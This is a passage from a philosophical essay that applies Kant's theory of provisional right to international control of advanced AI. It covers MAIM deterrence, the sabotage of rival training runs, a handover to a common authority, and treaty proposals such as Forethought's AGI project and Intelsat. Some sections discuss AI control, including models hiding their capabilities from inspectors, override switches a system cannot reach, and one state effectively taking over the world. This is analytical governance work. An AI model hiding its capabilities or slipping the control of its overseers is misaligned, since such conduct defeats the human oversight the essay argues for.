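Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in a position much like the one in §56. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its training runs or physically attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to do this whether or not the state would keep control of its AI. A state that lost control would endanger everyone, and a state that kept control of a powerful enough system could threaten the survival of the others. No state will make such a bid if it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

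To keep this standoff stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot the site and China would respond while it was being built.

MAIM does better on Kant's publicity test than the small states' secret plan does. A threat deters only those who know about it, and if sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues think, A couldn't escape the threat by striking first, so B could announce it without defeating its purpose. But this doesn't prove that the threat is just, because, as Kant warns, someone with enough power has no need to hide even unjust plans. Kant does accept policies that need publicity to succeed, but he explains that they work by removing distrust, whereas MAIM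 would work by keeping each side afraid of the other.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as an aggressive bid for dominance. A might build a data centre to develop medicines, and B might mistake it for the start of such a bid. Published thresholds would prevent some misunderstandings, but each side would still decide for itself whether the other had crossed one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, partly because it would slow both sides down, but also points out several problems. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation, and they would probably only delay AI progress, not stop it permanently. If projects became very hard to sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

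The last problem is awkward for A because protecting its network is one of the things it is most clearly permitted to do. The better A protects the system, the fewer mild ways B has of stopping it. Openness might help, but it could also increase the danger. Kant says that when a state hoards treasure, its neighbours might feel compelled to attack first, and that they are less likely to do so because it is difficult to find out how rich the state is. If A opened its data centres, B might discover that A was further ahead than it had feared. A would do better to combine openness with a concession, such as letting inspectors who answer to neither side order a pause.

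Hendrycks and colleagues reply to advocates of a voluntary moratorium that states will break treaties unless someone threatens force. Kant would agree that law needs force behind it, but he wants a common authority to hold that force. By his standard, states that refrain from attacking only because they fear sabotage are still in a condition of war (§54). Deterrence may still be worth having if it gives them time to create a common authority. B's threat is much easier to defend if A can end it by accepting impartial inspection or disconnecting the system than if A can end it only by falling behind B.

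### What the developer may do in months 0 to 4

In month 0 the developer may run the system, sell access to it and lock its network. Neither the developer nor A's government has yet offered anyone a hearing, so A can't use provisional right to justify force against other states that want the weights. A may still protect the developer's staff from attack.

In month 1, A publishes its standing offer to let an outside panel decide whether it should keep sole control. From then on, A may use force to keep out those who refuse the offer. It may also stop selling chips to B. The developer may work on a better model, but it should keep people in charge of the research and make sure a later authority could shut down or retrain the model.

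In month 2, B turns down the offer and sends its agents into the developer's network. The developer may remove them and keep the evidence. It should leave any response beyond A's borders to A's government, which should begin by asking B to repair the damage.

In month 3, the developer learns that B is catching up faster than expected. Some of its engineers suggest using the system to put small errors into B's training data, so that B's staff will blame themselves when their model performs badly. The developer may not do this, even though B broke into its network a month earlier. B's progress takes nothing from A, and the plan fails the publicity test because it would work only if B never heard of it.

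In month 4, B and the 40 other states propose their joint authority. They may not force A to join, and A may suggest different terms. While they negotiate, the developer may keep running the system for the hospitals that use it. If the developer had planned to publish the weights or start a full recursion that month, it must wait, because the negotiating states could not reverse either step.

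## When the interim ends and who takes over

B and 40 other states may end A's permission to keep them off its machines by force when they propose a joint authority in month 4. Kant says in §16 that permission under the permissive law lasts only until others consent to establish a civil condition. While they oppose one, the holding has the full effect of a guaranteed acquisition, because everyone has a duty to leave the state of nature.

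A holder can lose permission to exclude others well before the holding stops being provisional. Ruth has to stop driving Karl off the scrub on the day he agrees to see a judge, but the land isn't conclusively hers or his until the judge has ruled. Similarly, A could lose its permission to exclude others on the day the 41 governments make a serious offer, even if their authority needs another year to start work.

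### Whose consent counts

In §16, Kant calls the others only participants ("co-operators" in Hastie's translation) and doesn't say how many of them must agree. If he meant everyone on earth, A could keep its permission indefinitely by paying one small ally to refuse. If he meant a majority, states that rejected every court would gain the same protection as states that had accepted one.

It makes more sense to ask when the interim ends for each excluded party separately. Kant ties the holder's permission to other people's continuing opposition, so a holdout prolongs the interim only for itself. If state C rejects the proposal, A may keep C off its machines, but it can't cite C's refusal as a reason to exclude the 41. States that have said nothing don't count as opponents, since Kant presumes that people have done no wrong until they act. A would have to invite them before using force against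 them.

A holdout matters more if it is A's only serious rival. Suppose the 40 states stand by the proposal but B backs out. A would then put its system under a common authority while B kept its own outside it. A could fairly ask the authority to help defend A's system against B, or to let A keep enough control to defend it alone. But A couldn't fairly refuse to let the 40 states inspect anything until B joined, because they have no power over B and would suffer for what B did.

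Treaty drafters can create the same problem by accident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how states might end an agreement that restricts advanced AI, for example once they have created a joint global project to develop it. If the agreement requires that project to include a particular state, that state gains considerable influence over how long the restrictions last. Likewise, if the month 4 proposal took effect only once every nuclear power had joined, any one of them could prolong A's sole control.

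### What A's answer changes

If A accepts, someone has to look after the system while the parties set up the authority, and Kant gives no rule for this. A is probably the safest caretaker, because moving the weights in a hurry would make them easier to steal. A caretaker should let the other parties see what it is doing and leave the authority free to undo what it does. B would have to accept the same terms for its own system.

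If A asks for more time, its reason matters. By analogy with the delay that Kant allows a state in freeing another, A could ask for three months because the authority has no secure building for the weights, but not to finish training its next model. Brecher points out that when Kant similarly lets rulers put off correcting an unjust constitution, he requires them to work towards reform. A should therefore spend the three months helping to prepare the building. If nobody has chosen a site by month 7, the other states may reasonably treat the request as a refusal.

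If A refuses outright and the 41 governments put their own AI systems under a common authority, the governments take over the position A held. They now hold their systems in readiness for law, and A must leave those systems alone. They still may not seize A's data centres or force A to join. A can recover its position by changing its answer, because in §16 the effect of opposing a civil condition lasts only as long as the opposition does.

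### What would count as a public authority over AI

A board that A's developer appoints and can dismiss wouldn't be a public authority, even if it checked the company's work carefully. The month 4 proposal is better but incomplete. It offers a body that could inspect and issue rulings, but doesn't settle who would make the rules or enforce the rulings. By Ripstein's standard, the parties need a legislature and an executive as well as a court. A could ask for a legislature and an executive and still be ready to submit, provided it accepted that they would have power over A too.

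Treaties often stop short of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition with two organs, an Executive Council and a technical body. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director could immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of the computer clusters that the treaty covers, and the boundaries of forbidden research. This is close to legislative power. But each member of the Executive Council could veto the technical body's decisions. If A and B both sat on the Council, each could veto a limit meant for its own system.

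Powerful states may refuse to join without such a veto, and a treaty with vetoes could still prevent a disaster. But in a dispute over who may control A's system, a veto makes A the judge in its own case. Neither organ is a court, but the coalition would come much closer to what Kant requires, at least on this subject, if it also set up an independent tribunal whose rulings the Council couldn't veto.

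### A league or a state of states

Kant hesitated over how much authority states should create above themselves. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he argues that reason requires states, like individuals, to give up their lawless freedom and accept public law in a common state that grows until it includes every people. But he thinks states reject this idea in practice, even though it is correct in theory. He therefore settles for an alliance against war, which could hold hostility back but might fail at any time.

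In §61 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant doubts that anyone could govern the universal union that would make states' holdings conclusive. He recommends instead a permanent congress that its members could dissolve whenever they wished, unlike the United States of America, whose constitution makes the union indissoluble. His model is an assembly at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century, where most of the European courts, and even the smallest republics, brought their complaints. He says that Europe looked for a while like a single federated state that the nations had accepted as umpire, but that afterwards the law of nations survived only in books.

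A congress of this kind for AI would give A and B an umpire. Their holdings would stay provisional, since either could leave after an unwelcome ruling, but each would have a better way to settle disputes than sabotage or war. Kant says states can resolve their differences by something like a lawsuit only through such a congress.

His worry about size applies less to AI, because an authority over advanced AI would mostly have to watch the largest data centres and the factories that make their chips, not govern everyone's daily life. But states' unwillingness is as serious an obstacle as it was in Kant's day, because A would have to let outsiders enforce a ruling against a government with its own army and the best AI in the world.

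A's government might prefer another passage in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where Kant hopes that a powerful and enlightened people will form a republic and become the centre of a growing federation. A could offer to be that centre, but Kant gives the central republic no authority over the other states, which join to secure their own freedom.

### An interim that never ends

Kant forbids a state to postpone restoring another's freedom to "a nonexistent date" (Brecher's translation). Yet in §61 he seems to set such a date himself. If states hold things provisionally until a universal union exists, and that union is impracticable, A could say that its interim has no end, through no fault of its own.

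Messina (2019), in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis*, holds that acquired rights in our world never become conclusive, and he applies this view to sovereignty and territory as well as property. On the standard view, rights are provisional only in the state of nature and on the way out of it. §61 and the similar remark in §15 support Messina's view, as does §52, where Kant says that even citizens of a state have only provisional rights until the state becomes a pure republic, in which the law itself rules and no longer depends on particular persons.

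Messina thinks that every acquired right is provisional, and that this has more modest consequences than other scholars have supposed. If he is right, calling A's control provisional does little to restrain A. The restraint has to come from duties that A can carry out now. In §52, Kant says that a ruler whose constitution falls short of a republic may change it gradually, but must keep changing it until it meets that standard. A would likewise have to accept whatever partial authority becomes available, even if a universal union never does.

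Kant's remarks on the nobility show how an arrangement can end without a fixed final date. Kant thinks hereditary rank has no rightful basis, because ancestors can't pass on their merit. But he lets the state tolerate existing titles until public opinion matures, and end them gradually by leaving hereditary positions unfilled as they fall vacant. A's control could shrink similarly. Inspectors might arrive in month 5, an outside body might gain the power to pause the system in month 7, and in month 10 A might give up its ability to run the model without other states' keys. An observer could then check whether A's control was shrinking or growing without relying on A's stated intentions.

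This works only while A still needs something from the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China could in principle promise that whichever won a race to superintelligence would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would no longer have an incentive to share. On Kant's account, A would have the same duty to submit after such a victory, but nobody could enforce it. The other states should therefore seek a commitment in month 1, while B might still overtake A, and it should include steps that A can't later reverse.

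Some plans for developing AI aim at an end state but include no handover of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a nation racing to superintelligence probably hopes for a military advantage large enough to effectively take over the world. A state with that aim isn't holding its system in preparation for a civil condition, so it can't claim provisional right. The paper also discusses whether a national project could pursue safer aims, such as AI workers that bring a large economic advantage without pushing capabilities higher, and whether the country could turn this advantage into stable control. That might lower the risk of extinction, but it would still leave one country in control with no plan to hand over power.

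### Whether founding an authority is just another unilateral act

Critics of Kant's argument for the state would say that a handover only replaces one imposition with another. Slenzok and Trzcionka report Billy Christmas's objection that founding a state is no less unilateral than taking unowned land. If ten families in the valley set up a court and tell an eleventh to obey it, their choice gives the eleventh a new duty, just as Ruth's choice gave Karl one when she staked out her field.

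Slenzok and Trzcionka think that the state makes this problem worse, and that people have at least a prima facie duty to stay in the state of nature. They accuse Kant of the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's name for judging a real arrangement against an ideal one instead of against achievable alternatives. They don't claim to have proved that anarchy is better, and they admit that the comparison depends partly on complicated facts. Their warning is useful for AI because a badly designed world authority could be more dangerous than two rivals who keep each other in check. States should therefore compare A with an authority they could realistically create, including its likely faults.

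A Kantian can answer that someone who founds a court gives up the power to make the final decision, while someone who only claims land keeps it. If Ruth forces Karl to go before a judge with her, she submits to the judge's authority too. And on Kant's view, Ruth's choice doesn't create Karl's duty to accept some judge, because they both already had that duty.

In §52, Kant concedes that states probably began in violence, but asks rulers to bring the constitution closer to one that a people could give itself. The eleventh family can still complain that others chose the court and its rules. But if it has a share in making law, it can help change them, whereas Karl could never change Ruth's claim to the scrub.

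Christmas's objection is weaker between states, since Kant holds that nobody may force a state into a common constitution. An international authority over AI would have to begin with its members' consent, so some states may stay outside it for a long time.

The objection is much stronger when a controller designs its own successor. Suppose A answers the month 4 proposal with its own draft, in which A appoints the judges for life and only A can amend the rules. A would still have final control through the successor. A can write the first draft, because someone has to, but the others must be able to change it, and its rules must apply to A's system as they do to B's.

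The handover must also be final. Kant warns that former rulers who regained power might destroy the new institutions by their arbitrary will. A clause that returned the system to A whenever A disliked a ruling would create the same risk.

### What the new authority owes the old holder

Suppose A accepts, and after a year the authority is ready. A will probably want the authority to begin by confirming that the system belongs to A. Kant's remark in §9 that a civil constitution secures what people already have and Byrd and Hruschka's reading that provisional claims already bind everyone both seem to support this. But Anna Stilz and Rafeeq Hasan hold that a state may redistribute what people held provisionally.

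Stilz and Hasan have the better argument on this point. A provisional claim gets its authority from the law it anticipates. If Ruth's claim to the scrub could overrule the legislature when it met, the claim would have been conclusive all along. But under §9, the legislature still shouldn't treat the whole valley as ownerless on its first day. It should have a general reason for moving a fence, and the same reason should apply to Karl's fence.

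An authority over AI could let A keep its data centres while the authority decides what may run on them, as a haulier keeps his lorries when the law limits their weight. It could also take A's most advanced system into public ownership, with whatever compensation it thought fair. In either case it would have to apply the same rule to B's system. If it took over A's system and left B's alone, the 41 governments would have used the authority to take what they wanted.

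The authority would probably need the developer's engineers. Kant argues that a ruler may not dismiss officials on a whim, because competence takes long preparation and frequent changes would fill public offices with people who weren't ready for them. The engineers hold no public office yet, but the argument about competence gives the authority a good reason to hire and keep them. It doesn't justify leaving the company in charge, since the engineers would now work for the public.

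### Overseeing systems more capable than the overseers

An authority with fair judges and a good constitution might still not understand the system it had taken over. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. The paper tests a superintelligent system with limited public authority against six standards and finds structural failures in four. Better institutional design might fix two of these by keeping the system's scope limited and the institutions resilient. The other two would need new theory, because citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons or effectively contest a power permanently so far beyond their own.

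Rost observes that when AI governs people, checks that normally work independently begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee the system. This seems to carry over to the case here, where people would govern the AI, though that is an inference. If inspectors can't tell whether A's model is hiding what it can do, the judges will have poor evidence and the legislature will be guessing when it sets limits. Adding another committee wouldn't help if it relied on the same inspectors.

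A could argue that its engineers understand the system best and should therefore stay in charge. They may well understand it better than anyone else, but even they wouldn't fully understand a sufficiently capable system. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives someone authority over others. The engineers could advise the authority without having the power to overrule it.

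The authority's best protection would be a means of control that works even if the system is cleverer than the authority. Rost requires that people be able to override a governing AI without abilities beyond their own. For a system in a data centre, that might mean a power switch the system can't reach. The authority could also forbid anyone to train systems it can't oversee. If nobody can oversee a system, moving it from A to an international body doesn't make it safe, and the authority should keep it switched off.

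### Plans with an end date

Some recent proposals, several of them from the research organisation Forethought, would make control of advanced AI temporary from the beginning. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to interim terms, and definitive terms would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

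The draft includes safeguards against one founder keeping everything. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures would physically limit American control, so the other founders wouldn't have to rely only on a promise.

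The votes, which depend on equity, are less evenly divided. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15% together. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone and block any proposal. Major decisions would need two thirds, and the founders' combined 67% is just enough. China could buy equity and vote, but it couldn't stop the founders if they agreed.

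Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but suggests that nothing better may be feasible. That may be a good reason to begin with nine countries, but it doesn't give the nine any authority over the rest. They could rightfully decline to trade AI products with a country that refused to stop training large models. If they also claimed the right to judge that country's conduct, they would be in the position of the ten families. They would also be competing with the outsiders whose standing they judged, since they would be building AGI themselves. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant calls a government despotic if it both makes the laws and carries them out.

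The timing is a further weakness, because the five years would begin only after the project had built AGI, when the United States might no longer need its partners. The draft also sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

Forethought modelled the project on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's interim did end. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return, the United States had to convene negotiations for a permanent agreement in which every party could help determine policy. Talks began in February 1969, the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.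 The permanent agreement capped the American share of the vote at 40%, and COMSAT's management ended after a transition lasting until 1979.

This is encouraging evidence that a leading state will sometimes give up a dominant position on schedule. But the United States wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War, and it needed them to build ground stations or let American firms build them. And a satellite telephone network couldn't help its owner defy everyone else. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. That dependence might similarly restrain the United States, provided the dependence lasts until the handover.

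Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns in one note that after a large enough intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and it therefore recommends explicitly interim arrangements. In another note, it proposes that the United States pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very short, given that Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on a text about satellites. The plan would be more realistic if governments had drafts ready before the pause began.

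*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reverses the order. States would first restrict everyone's AI development and could end the agreement once a joint global project existed, though others would remain under the original restrictions. During the interim, no state would hold a system and grow used to its advantages. But the paper warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member, so the members would still need a court that could rule against the project.

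| Plan | What ends the interim | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, as Forethought describes it | A duty to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect in 1973 | The same organisation, with a smaller American vote and new management |
| Forethought's AGI project | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner | Terms still to be negotiated |
| The one-month pause in Forethought's series | The end of the month | Whatever treaties the countries have drafted |
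| Restrictions until a joint project exists, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | The creation of the project | The project, while others stay restricted |

If A and the 41 governments wrote their own plan in month 4, they would need to decide what happens if the talks fail. Suppose they agreed that A must switch off its system in month 16 unless they had settled permanent terms by then. A would no longer gain by stalling, but B would, since it could wait for A's lead to disappear. They could remove that incentive by applying the same deadline to B's system.
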